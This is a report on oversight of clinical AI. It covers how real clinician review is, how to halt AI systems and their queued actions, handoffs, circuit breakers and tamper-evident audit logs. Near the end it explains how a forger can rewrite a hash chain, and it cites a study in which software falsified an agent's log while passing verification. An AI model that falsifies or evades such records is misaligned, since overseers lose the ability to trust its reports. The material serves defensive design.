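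The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

A Viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues in *The Lancet* of 6 June 2026 similarly criticises "human in the loop" oversight, in which a person reviews the AI's output before it affects a patient. According to Pakenham-Walsh's summary in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), they call such oversight "symbolic reassurance" because clinicians lack the conditions to question the output properly. They add that a single reviewer won't see harms that fall on particular groups of patients, and that current governance makes individuals responsible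 while hiding the institution's part. They want to move liability towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

Human review can work when people have time to do it and can see what is wrong, so "symbolic" is too strong as a general description. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition.

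The criticism is stronger on incentives. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool was right. A clinician who is short of time therefore has good reasons to accept the flag.

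### Signs of a real review

Software can record several signs that a clinician has examined a case.

**Time spent** is the easiest evidence to collect. A very short time is evidence that the clinician didn't read the summary, since nobody can read a full page in four seconds. A long time may mean only that the clinician left the window open while seeing another patient, and staff who know about the timer can leave it open deliberately.

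A source can also mislead a clinician, so **opening the source data** is weaker evidence of assessment than it looks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then read an AI's answer and judged whether its cited sources supported it. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% once they could change their answers. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, but a log would correctly record that the physician had consulted the evidence in all 15 cases.

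**Edits** show that someone worked on the text, but not that they corrected the important errors, since an edit may only fix a comma. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study of AI-drafted replies to patients in which physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors. A clinician may also assess a good draft and find nothing to edit.

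**Written reasons** reveal more if they are specific. A menu option such as "clinical judgement" takes one tap and fits every case. Free text is harder to fake, but a clinician can paste the same sentence each time or have another AI write it. A reason is most convincing when it contains a fact that was not in the package.

**The rate of disagreement** is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. Agreement rates like those from Utah's pilot have the same weakness. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer will disagree with it two or three times in 120 cases on average, and has about a 9% chance of never disagreeing (0.98¹²⁰). A reviewer who approves everything would have a similar count that day. If managers set a target for disagreement, staff can meet it by overriding trivial details.

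**Planted errors** are the clearest test of whether a clinician assessed the case, because the hospital knows what the reviewer should have found. The software must intercept each planted error before it can affect a patient. Crude errors will make reviewers look better than they are, and people who suspect a test may be unusually alert. Each reviewer will also see only a few planted errors. One who catches eight out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%, so the results are better for judging a team or a screen design than for ranking individuals.

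Clinicians' own accounts of how carefully they check are less reliable than any of these records, but still informative. In Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues' *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), 56 regular users of AI for documentation at a Romanian hospital said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. Those who trusted the AI more checked less. Nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

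### Two minutes a case

Suppose a hospital gives one clinician 120 AI-handled cases to review in a four-hour session. The clinician has an average of two minutes per case. If phone calls and questions from colleagues take 40 minutes, the average falls to 100 seconds.

Several studies have timed comparable work. *For the record* reports that editing an AI-drafted note took a mean of 4.5 minutes in simulations. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, timed eye doctors in Kyoto, and their estimates imply that reviewing and editing an AI-drafted discharge summary took about six and a half minutes. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, found that doctors took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb a simulated record of ten contacts with a general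 practice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found that diagnosing a written case with an AI's help took about ten and a half minutes when the AI gave its opinion first.

| Task | Time per case | Cases in four hours | Time for 120 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an AI-drafted note | 4 min 30 s | 53 | 9 hours |
| Review and edit an AI-drafted discharge summary | 6 min 27 s | 37 | 13 hours |
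| Read a record of ten contacts | 7 min 8 s | 33 | 14 hours |
| Diagnose a case with AI help | 10 min 31 s | 22 | 21 hours |

Some cases do take less than two minutes. The fastest reading in Shemtob and colleagues' study took 85 seconds, and a routine refill may need less. But a reviewer can't give all 120 cases the kind of check in the table. Even a reviewer who spends only 30 seconds on most of them has time to read only about 27 records properly, although the log will show approvals for all 120.

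Miura and colleagues call the work of checking AI output a "verification tax" and warn that it can become invisible labour if nobody budgets for it. In the Kyoto trial, physicians seemed to take longer to correct AI-drafted referral letters than to write their own, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to make the clinician explicitly adopt or override each AI suggestion. Mastari (2026) proposes, without trial data, treating each decision as the basic unit of safety and linking it to the audit trail. The main advantage is that "accepted the case" and "agreed with the AI" become separate entries, so Dr B could accept responsibility for the patient while rejecting the muscle-strain theory. A builder should require a reason for both choices. If only overrides need one, the software adds to the pressure to agree, which Toro-Tobon describes.

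The clinician also needs something definite to agree or disagree with. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built a system that logs the probability of every option it considers at each step. In one patient, the logged probability of a clot in the lung rose from 0.45 after an abdominal scan to 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can challenge a step like that, but the log doesn't show whether anyone did.

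Another approach is to record the clinician's view before showing the AI's. In the Columbia-led study, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its view first, which supports this approach. Everett and colleagues' trial of 70 physicians is less favourable. Overall scores were similar in either order (85% with the AI first, 82% with the clinician first), but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. However, the AI in that trial was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so deferring to it tended to help.

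The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI went first. The AI was apparently copying the physician, so its agreement did little to confirm the diagnoses. The software has to hide each one's opinion from the other to keep the two independent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and argues for combining separately made human and AI judgements instead of showing the clinician the AI's advice. For accountability, a prior view is useful mainly because it shows what the clinician thought before the AI could influence them.

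Warnings can improve judgement too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. But a traffic light does not prove that the clinician thought about the case, and a wrong green light could make their judgement worse.

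Workload caps address the cause most directly. Based on the times in the table, a hospital that wants someone to read every record would plan for about 30 cases a session, not 120. This is expensive, and managers may prefer to add another checkbox, but that wouldn't provide the ten additional hours needed to read all 120 records.

Giving only a sample of cases a second review takes less work than reviewing them all twice. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 (4.7%) of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for errors. A sample of that size can reveal a pattern but will miss most individual mistakes. If reviewers overlook 20 errors in 1,000 cases, a random 5% sample will contain one of them on average. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision, so that they don't just defer to it.

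A hospital with limited money should probably cap clinicians' workload first, then require them to record briefly whether they adopted or overrode the AI's recommendation when a decision could cause serious harm. Where it takes only seconds, it is worth having clinicians also record their own view before they see the recommendation. The hospital can check whether the arrangement works by reviewing samples of cases and planting errors.

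### Objections from clinicians

Clinicians will reasonably object to the extra clicks. If each entry takes 20 seconds, 120 of them take 40 minutes, a sixth of the session. A reasons box on every routine case would leave less time for review. Limiting entries to serious decisions and letting clinicians dictate them reduces the time needed, but the hospital still has to count the remaining time in the workload.

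A second worry is surveillance. A log of how long each nurse looked at each screen could easily become a disciplinary tool, and staff would soon learn to produce numbers that look good. Hospitals can set staffing levels from pooled figures and allow access to individual logs only for investigations of particular cases. They should agree those rules with staff before collecting any data. The rules won't remove the worry completely, because a court can still order a hospital to disclose the logs.

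A clinician who expects a lawyer to read every entry may also write vague reasons, or follow the AI because agreement seems easier to justify. It helps to let clinicians record "uncertain" and to ask them for one fact instead of a long explanation.

The record can also protect clinicians if it includes their working conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* says that real oversight requires clinicians to have time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. If the record showed that Dr B had nine other urgent cases open, an inquiry would look at whoever set the staffing.

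### What Dr B's record would need to contain

For the knee patient, a useful record would have six entries.

| Entry | What Dr B's record might say |
|---|---|
| Information seen | The 19:11 version of the card, including the AI's suggestion of a clot. |
| Decision on the AI's inference | Adopted. "Breathless at rest and off apixaban since Wednesday." |
| New facts from the call | Whether the patient has chest pain, has any allergies or is alone. |
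| Clinical decision | Whether to send an ambulance, and why. |
| Correction of the AI's actions | Whether Dr B told the patient to ignore the 19:05 exercise message. |
| Working conditions | Other urgent cases open at 19:11, and whether Dr B could open the hospital record. |

The three new facts are the strongest evidence that Dr B assessed the case, because the card listed them as unknown and Dr B could learn them only by asking. A recording of the call, if the hospital keeps one, would confirm the answers. The first entry shows that Dr B saw the AI's suggestion before speaking to the patient, so nobody should later present Dr B's agreement with it as an independent second opinion.

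None of this should delay the phone call. Dr B can dictate the entries once the patient is safe, and the software should record both when the events happened and when Dr B described them.

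## Stopping the system and the actions it has already started

At 18:53 the follow-up system told the patient that a surgeon would phone, ended the call and marked the conversation as paused. But no person or software stopped the text that went out at 19:05, so Dr B had exercise advice to correct.

The pause covered only the conversation. The follow-up system had scheduled a series of exercise reminders on Tuesday, when the patient left hospital, and passed them to a separate text-messaging service. That service sends each message when it is due and doesn't check whether the conversation is paused.

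Two changes would have prevented this. The pause after urgent symptoms could apply to the patient instead of the conversation, and cancel every queued message with that patient's identifier. The messaging service could also check for a halt immediately before sending each message, which would catch any message the cancellation missed. If it can't complete this check, it should hold routine messages and alert staff.

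### Four scopes of halt

A halt should stop the dangerous activity and as little else as possible. Each hospital has to set its own rules, but these would be reasonable starting points for a follow-up service.

| Scope | Who may order it | How fast it must work | Cost to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, such as a text message | The patient or any member of staff | Before the action takes effect, which may mean within seconds | Usually a short delay |
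| One patient | The patient or any clinician caring for them | Within a minute | Nobody follows up the patient until a person takes over |
| One workflow, such as calls after knee surgery | The nurse or doctor in charge of the shift, or an automatic rule | Within five minutes | Every patient in the workflow waits for staff |
| The whole service | A named senior clinician or the head of IT security, one of whom is always on call | Within five minutes of the order, though the decision may take longer | Hundreds of patients may lose contact at once |

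The two narrow halts need no permission because stopping one text by mistake does little harm. Stopping everything can do a great deal of harm. In February 2026, the University of Mississippi Medical Center took all its systems offline after a ransomware attack unrelated to clinical AI. KIOS's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the center closed all 35 of its clinics in the state and cancelled appointments, including chemotherapy. Its hospitals and emergency departments stayed open, with staff using paper.

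Hospitals sometimes shut off a whole system because they have no way to stop only part of it. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes an American healthcare organisation that blocked access to a decision-support tool after finding that one physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. The block prevented further entries, but it couldn't by itself retrieve the information already entered.

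Leaders at Parkview Health and some other health systems now design an AI tool's kill switch before launch, according to *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026). A switch for the whole tool would still cover only the last row of the table.

### Reversing, compensating and delaying

Software can delete a draft order before a clinician signs it, and the patient is no worse off. It can usually also withdraw a blood test request before anyone takes the sample.

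A prescription that has reached a pharmacy is harder to take back. American clinics can stop it from being dispensed by sending a CancelRx message to the pharmacy's software over the same Surescripts network that carried the prescription. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2022) studied the introduction of CancelRx at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system where staff previously had to phone or fax the pharmacy. The share of cancellations that took effect at the pharmacy rose by an estimated 77.7 percentage points, and the average delay fell from about 27 hours to within the same day.

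The pharmacy's records contained only dates, so a "same day" cancellation could still have come after the patient collected the drug. A patient can collect a drug an hour after the clinic sends the prescription, and cancelling it after that changes only the record. The result also comes from a health system that owns the pharmacies. Two earlier studies that Watterson and colleagues cite found success rates of 92% and 93%. At 93%, a hospital that halted a renewal service and had to cancel 200 prescriptions would have about 14 left for staff to follow up by phone.

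Those 14 could take time. In interviews for Watterson, Stone and colleagues' *CancelRx case study* (2023), a medical assistant described "cannot cancel" messages about prescriptions that patients had moved to another pharmacy. The assistant had to phone the first pharmacy to find out where the prescription had gone. Before CancelRx, several assistants had not known about the message folder that told them to contact pharmacies.

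Staff cannot reverse advice that a patient has already read. They can only compensate by phoning the patient to correct the advice and ask what the patient has done in the meantime. A correction sent by text is a poor substitute for a call because the patient may miss it.

For actions that are hard to reverse and not urgent, the best protection is a delay before they take effect. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that held prescriptions for pharmacist review before issuing them. Of 1,384 reviewed prescriptions, the hospital never issued 243. Pharmacists disapproved of 220, but the hospital still issued 81 of those. For another 295, the review period apparently ran out before a pharmacist decided, and the hospital issued 221 of them.

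A delay helps only if someone uses it, and the designer has to choose what happens when it expires. A routine reminder can lapse without much harm. A renewal for a patient who is about to run out of tablets should go to a named person, because letting it lapse could be as dangerous as sending it. Urgent actions, such as telling a breathless patient to call an ambulance, should have no delay. The exercise text had waited in a queue for three days, long enough to cancel it if the 18:53 pause had reached that queue.

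### A halt, step by step

For a halt of the whole follow-up workflow, the procedure would run as follows.

1. **Block new actions.** IT staff withdraw the software's permission to make calls, send messages and place orders. They do this at the connections to other systems, because faulty software may not obey an instruction to stop. Calls in progress end with a fixed script that gives the patient a number to ring.
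2. **Find the actions in flight.** Staff get the list from the messaging service, the pharmacy network and the booking system, and compare it with the AI system's own list, which may be incomplete.
3. **Cancel or reverse them.** They start with the most dangerous and wait for each receiving system to confirm. A cancellation request without a confirmation remains open.
4. **Tell the people affected.** These include patients who have received doubtful advice, patients who are expecting a call, and the clinicians and pharmacies who rely on the service.
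5. **Move to the safe state.** The system makes no contact with patients, and every screen that normally shows its results shows that it has stopped.
6. **Hand patients to a staffed fallback.** A named nurse accepts the list of patients, with the most urgent at the top.
7. **Record the halt.** The record includes who ordered it, when and why, the software version, and what happened to each action in flight.
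8. **Set the conditions for restart.** Someone other than the vendor has to agree that the system meets them.

The steps overlap in practice. The fallback nurse should start phoning the sickest patients while IT staff are still looking for queued messages. Staff can easily forget to tell patients, who may not realise that anything has changed. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) notes that patients and families are often the first to detect harm, but that much clinical AI is invisible to them.

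The hospital and the vendor also need to agree on who does what. *From Static Records to Virtual Digital Patients*, a proposed framework for governing medical data, makes healthcare institutions responsible for suspending access, preserving evidence and notifying people, while developers patch the software or roll it back to an earlier version. The institution needs to preserve the evidence before any rollback, which can overwrite the settings that caused the problem. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the institution keep its own record of the deployed version, which would let it check that the vendor has restored the right one.

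The fallback usually takes more resources than any other part of stopping the system. If the service makes 200 calls on a Friday and a nurse needs ten minutes for each, making those calls by hand takes more than 33 hours of nursing time. Few hospitals have that many nurses free, so most need to decide in advance which calls can wait until Monday.

Replacing staff with AI leaves fewer people to take over when the system stops. Soha's *Bệnh viện Mỹ sa thải y tá theo dõi nhịp tim*, a Vietnamese report based on an article in Futurism, describes plans by a Mercy Health hospital in Springfield, Ohio, to cut dozens of technicians who watch patients' heart rhythms and have AI-assisted software send alerts directly to the bedside. The hospital expects nurses to respond faster, but if the software or the network fails, nurses with several patients each may have to watch the monitors as well. Even where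 staff remain, they may be out of practice at working without the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals are very online*, an opinion article, points out that many clinicians have spent their whole careers with digital systems, and calls for regular drills without those systems.

### Taking over from the AI and handing back

Before launch, a hospital also has to define how authority passes to a clinician and back to the system. *2.6 Handling change during operation*, guidance from the University of York's SAM demonstrator project on the safety of AI in healthcare, lists questions to settle. It reports no trial, but the questions cover issues that a stop button doesn't resolve.

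The guidance begins with two kinds of limit. The system may cross a soft limit, which warns that a handover is coming, but must never cross a hard limit. In follow-up calls, calf pain alone could be a soft limit that alerts the on-call team. Calf pain with breathlessness would be a hard limit, and the system may not manage that patient by itself.

During the handover, the system is in a "transfer state". It can carry on working, hold its output steady or return to the last output known to be safe. The choice depends on the treatment. For example, an AI system that holds an insulin infusion steady while the patient's blood sugar is falling may cause harm, but stopping the insulin is also dangerous for some patients.

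The hospital must also decide how long the transfer state may last. For the knee patient, the specification requires a senior surgeon to be brought in after 25 minutes but sets no final limit. The hospital should add one, perhaps at 30 minutes, when the switchboard sends an ambulance without waiting for a surgeon. The AI system should not take the case back just because nobody has accepted it.

After a clinician takes over, the system can be "off", meaning it plays no further part in the patient's care, or in "hot standby", meaning it keeps running so that it can resume later. Hot standby suits a deterioration score because the software can keep calculating risks without alerting anyone, and the hospital can compare those scores with patients' outcomes before restarting the alerts. However, staff may see the software running and wrongly assume it will still alert them. For the knee patient,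 off is the better choice because there is no reason for the software to contact the patient again that evening.

York's guidance calls for re-engagement criteria but leaves their content to the hospital. For a single patient, the clinician in charge should have to hand the patient back explicitly, rather than a timer doing so. For a workflow, sensible criteria are that staff know the cause of the halt, have tested the repair on the cases that led to the halt, and have dealt with every action still in progress. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review, recommends repeating validation before reactivation where a change to the software or equipment warrants it.

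The restart can also be gradual. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes autonomy in a heading as "a dial, not a switch". For its first week back, a follow-up system could draft messages for nurses to send, and only after that send routine ones by itself. This would also help when nobody has found the cause of the fault, as long as the nurses have time to read the drafts.

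### Why hospitals and companies have switched AI off

The best-documented case is the University of Michigan's pause of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which tells staff which patients may have sepsis. The hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's output three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems, including Michigan. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

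In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. COVID-19 causes fever, so fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as reliably. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, because they didn't measure accuracy and because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Karandeep Singh of Michigan is an author of both papers. Nurses in a crisis could not deal with so many alerts, so the hospital was probably right to stop them and didn't have to settle the cause first.

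Many of the stops in 2025 and 2026 were less dramatic. Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI navigator that directed patients to care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it pointed them to urgent or emergency care when they had better options, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ’25*. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio relaunched a service-desk chatbot because its opt-out failed. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) lists Renown's fall-detection AI cameras among the tools health systems are dropping, some because patients ignored them and others because Epic's own software made them redundant.

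Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that Frimley Health, in England, paused a trial of Epic's AI note-writing tool before it began because the tool had not been through the trust's internal governance. Stopping is least disruptive at this stage because no patient depends on the system yet. National bodies can also intervene. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reports that NHS England warned hospital trusts and GPs against adopting non-compliant AI.

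Joe Braidwood and Richard Stott shut down Yara, an AI therapy app with a few thousand users, in November 2025. In *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025), Braidwood said that nothing alarming had happened on the app but that AI was dangerous for people in crisis. Yara had also run out of money in July, and a new Illinois law against AI therapy had made it harder to raise more. The app already had a separate mode for moving users towards other help, because Braidwood thought that simply stopping was not enough for someone in crisis.

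Yara (2025) left users a list of staffed helplines. Some were open around the clock, but the eating-disorder line closed at weekends, so anyone using such a list as a fallback has to check the hours. Announcing a closing date in advance gives users time to find other help. The therapy chatbot Woebot did this, giving 30 June 2025 as its date, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*. Earkick, with more than 250,000 users, disappeared from the App Store in April 2026 while Common Sense Media (2026) was testing it.

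### Automatic circuit breakers and orders from people

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts software automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit. It works at any hour and doesn't depend on someone being willing to annoy a manager, but it responds only to the measurement it is set to track.

Wong and colleagues' weekly figures show that the choice of measurement affects when a breaker trips. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals averaged about 921 alerts a day, and about 9% of patients triggered one. A breaker set to trip when the number of alerts rose 50% above that average would have tripped in the week beginning 28 days after the first case. One set to trip at a 50% rise in the share of patients with alerts would have tripped two weeks earlier. Michigan's nurses got the alerts paused between those two dates. These are pooled figures, so a breaker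 in a single hospital might have behaved differently.

Neither breaker could have shown that the alerts were wrong, because both would have detected a change in the patients as readily as a fault in the model. Stopping accurate alerts during a pandemic could have led to deaths. A breaker that checks every hour and wrongly trips once in 1,000 checks will cause about nine false stops a year. Requiring two breaches in a row would prevent many of them but would delay a genuine stop by an hour.

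Missed stops are harder to notice because a missing alert doesn't interrupt anyone, whereas nurses complain when they get too many. A tool at Penn Medicine was meant to prompt doctors to have an important discussion with patients, which might have spared some of them unnecessary chemotherapy. Its performance weakened during the pandemic. *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, a KFF Health News article, reports that the tool failed to prompt doctors hundreds of times, according to the lead author of a study of it. A breaker therefore needs a lower limit on the number of alerts as well as an upper one.

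People can notice problems that no one thought to measure, but they often aren't sure whether something is wrong. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% didn't know whether they had.

Staff may not stop an AI system even when they are sure they should. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a hospital where an AI tool pushed staff towards a treatment that was wrong for a patient with damaged kidneys, although the evidence was in front of them and nobody acted in bad faith. A newly qualified nurse may also hesitate to stop a service that the medical director chose, and a nurse with eight patients may not have time to find out how to stop it.

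NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *Avoiding the AI “off switch”* summarises a white paper warning that clinicians may reject AI tools they find burdensome or a threat to their judgement. A hospital should record the reason for every stop, because frequent stops for inconvenience are a sign that the tool needs redesigning.

Breakers are best for narrow stops where a mistake would do little harm, such as holding routine texts if the system sends ten times the usual number. For a whole workflow, the breaker could hold non-urgent actions and phone the person in charge, who then decides about the rest. Any nurse should be able to start the same process with one call. If the person in charge doesn't answer within five minutes, the workflow should stop, so that a junior nurse never has to overrule anyone. Restarting should always require a senior person.

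### From the stop order to the last effect

The most useful measure of a halt is the time from the stop order to the system's last effect on a patient. Vendors may prefer to report the time the software takes to stop, which is shorter and easier to measure. For the knee patient, the conversation paused within a second at 18:53, but the text arrived 12 minutes later. If the patient followed it, the effect lasted until they stopped exercising, which may not have been before Dr B called at 19:14.

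With prescriptions, the gap can be far longer. If Utah ended its agreement with Doctronic today, a patient could keep taking tablets from a 90-day renewal for three months. Most of those renewals would be safe, so a hospital should first decide which effects it wants to stop, then measure how long they take to stop.

The report should give the longest time, because an average would hide the worst cases. If a halt cancels 99 texts immediately and a patient reads the hundredth two hours later, the average is just over a minute, but the longest time is two hours. If nobody has confirmed that an action was cancelled or corrected, its elapsed time is still increasing, and the report should list it as open.

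A second timer should run from the same stop order until a named person takes over the patient's care. The follow-up system stopped talking to the knee patient at 18:53 and Dr B accepted the case at 19:11, so for 18 minutes the patient received only the message about exercise.

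## Keeping records that can be checked for tampering and gaps

Someone with access to an ordinary log could change the time of Dr B's acceptance from 19:11 to 19:06 without leaving any sign of the change. Those 18 minutes would then become 13, and the handoff would appear to have met its 19:07 deadline.

The methods for exposing such a change are old and need few resources. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces their development from linked timestamps to logs that protect entries written before a break-in, and then to the public logs that now list websites' security certificates. Gaps are harder to detect because an unrecorded event leaves nothing to check.

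### What to record for one handoff

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, was still a final draft in September 2026. For now, a hospital has to write its own list of what to log. For the knee patient, it could look like this.

| Record | What the log would hold | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff number | One number, used by every organisation involved | Which entries belong to this case? |
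| Inputs | The call recording, and the discharge list as it stood at 18:52 | What could the system have known? |
| Versions | The model, its instructions, the trigger rules and the message templates | Has the software changed since? |
| Trigger | Calf pain with breathlessness, 18:52 | Why did the handoff start, and did it start on time? |
| Recipient lookup | The rota entry for Dr A, the end of the shift and the phone number found | Why did the message go to Dr A? |
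| Message states | Sent, delivered, opened and acknowledged, with the system that reported each | Where did the message stop? |
| Package | The 18:52 and 19:11 cards, as the phone displayed them | What did each surgeon have? |
| Acceptance or refusal | Dr B, 19:11, and how the software confirmed Dr B's identity | Who held responsibility? |
| Other actions | The exercise text, scheduled on Tuesday and sent at 19:05 | What else did the system do to the patient? |
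| Halts | The 18:53 pause, its scope, and the fate of each queued message | Did the system stop? |
| Outcome | The examination, the diagnosis and the time of closure | How did the handoff end? |

The log has to store copies of the inputs, because the discharge list may change later. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, a study of what doctors did after opening alerts, reports that recovering a health record's past state was one of its main problems.

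Pissarra and Souza also want each piece of evidence to carry four times rather than one: when the event happened, when someone documented it, when it reached the system, and when the system's conclusions first reflected it. The knee patient mentioned stopping apixaban at 18:49. If the transcription software took until 18:54 to process that sentence, the card sent to Dr A at 18:52 could not have included it, and a reviewer could see why from the four times.

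Failed attempts need entries too. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that work across organisations, in which the receiving organisation logs the requests it allows but not those it refuses. That would be a bad choice for a clinical handoff. If the hospital's paging software rejected a message because of a badly formatted phone number, an investigator would want to find a record of the rejection.

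### What EHR audit logs cover

American hospitals already keep an audit log of EHR activity, because the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires one. The log records who logged in, when and from where, and which parts of a chart they viewed or changed. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that in malpractice cases these logs can show whether someone altered a note after writing it, or whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours later. For the knee patient, the log would show whether Dr B opened the discharge list before phoning.

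An EHR audit log would miss most of the handoff, because the rota lookup, the message to Dr A's phone and the switchboard's call all took place outside the EHR. Researchers who use these logs to study clinicians' work have the same problem. In the review *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, 22 articles reported that the logs miss activity outside the EHR, and 13 reported that they may lack the detail to follow complex workflows. According to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, the entries also need to be interpreted by people who know the clinic. Some hospitals delete the logs after a limited time to save space.

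FHIR offers a common format for the missing parts. Its AuditEvent record type holds who did what, when, where and why. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, a draft of the next version, has separate fields for the time an event occurred and the time a system recorded it. Only the recording time is compulsory, so a builder should require both. The draft's examples of events to log include software shutdowns and rule changes, so the format is well suited to recording halts.

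HL7 also recommends that every system involved in an event write its own AuditEvent, deliberately creating duplicates. If the AI system, the messaging service and the phone app should each have logged the message to Dr A, and only two did, the missing entry shows where to look for the fault. However, AuditEvent has no dedicated field for linking an entry to the previous one, so protection against tampering has to come from the software that stores the entries.

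The other useful record type, Provenance, describes how a piece of information was produced. For the card that Dr B received, it could name the AI system and its version, the prompt, the discharge list and call recording used as inputs, and any person who checked the result. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide for trial use, requires a label on all data that AI has influenced but leaves Provenance optional. The label doesn't identify the model or show whether a clinician reviewed its output. A hospital that wants those details has to require Provenance in its contract with the vendor.

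### How a hash chain exposes a change

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to construct other data with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. A simplified rule could multiply the previous hash by 3, add the entry's time as a four-digit number, and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses zero as the previous hash.

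| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Hash after 19:11 becomes 19:06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 18:52, message sent to Dr A | 0 × 3 + 1852 = 1852 | 852 | 852 |
| 2. 19:11, Dr B accepts | 852 × 3 + 1911 = 4467 | 467 | 462 |
| 3. 19:14, Dr B calls the patient | 467 × 3 + 1914 = 3315 | 315 | 300 |

Suppose someone changes only the time in entry 2. A reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 462, but the log contains 467, so the change is obvious. If the forger replaces 467 with 462, entry 3 no longer fits, because the reviewer now gets 300 where the log has 315. Once the forger replaces that too, the whole chain is consistent, and no check of the log alone will find anything wrong.

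One of two defences against a complete rewrite like this is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. It stops an intruder who doesn't have the key, but not the vendor, who does.

The other is an outside witness. After entry 3, the software sends the latest hash, 315, to somebody the forger doesn't control, such as a commercial timestamping service or the hospital's auditor. The forged log ends in 300, which doesn't match the witness's 315. The witness receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the patient.

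Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these layers on artificial logs of 10,000 entries. They altered entries at ten positions, and a chain alone exposed all but the edit to the final entry, which had no later entry to check it against. An extra hash over each group of 100 entries exposed that edit too. In a harder test, they built two internally consistent versions of the same log, as a company might do to show one to the hospital and another to a court. Only the outside witness exposed the conflict between them.

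### What an intact chain can't show

A log can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. For example, if the vendor's clock is right and the clock in the hospital's switchboard software is five minutes slow, the log will show a report at 18:52 and an acceptance at 19:06, and the chain will protect the false time from changes just as it would a true one.

A hash chain can also miss deliberate falsehoods. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the software around a coding agent so that the software falsified its own log while running. In 14 runs it left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The software's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

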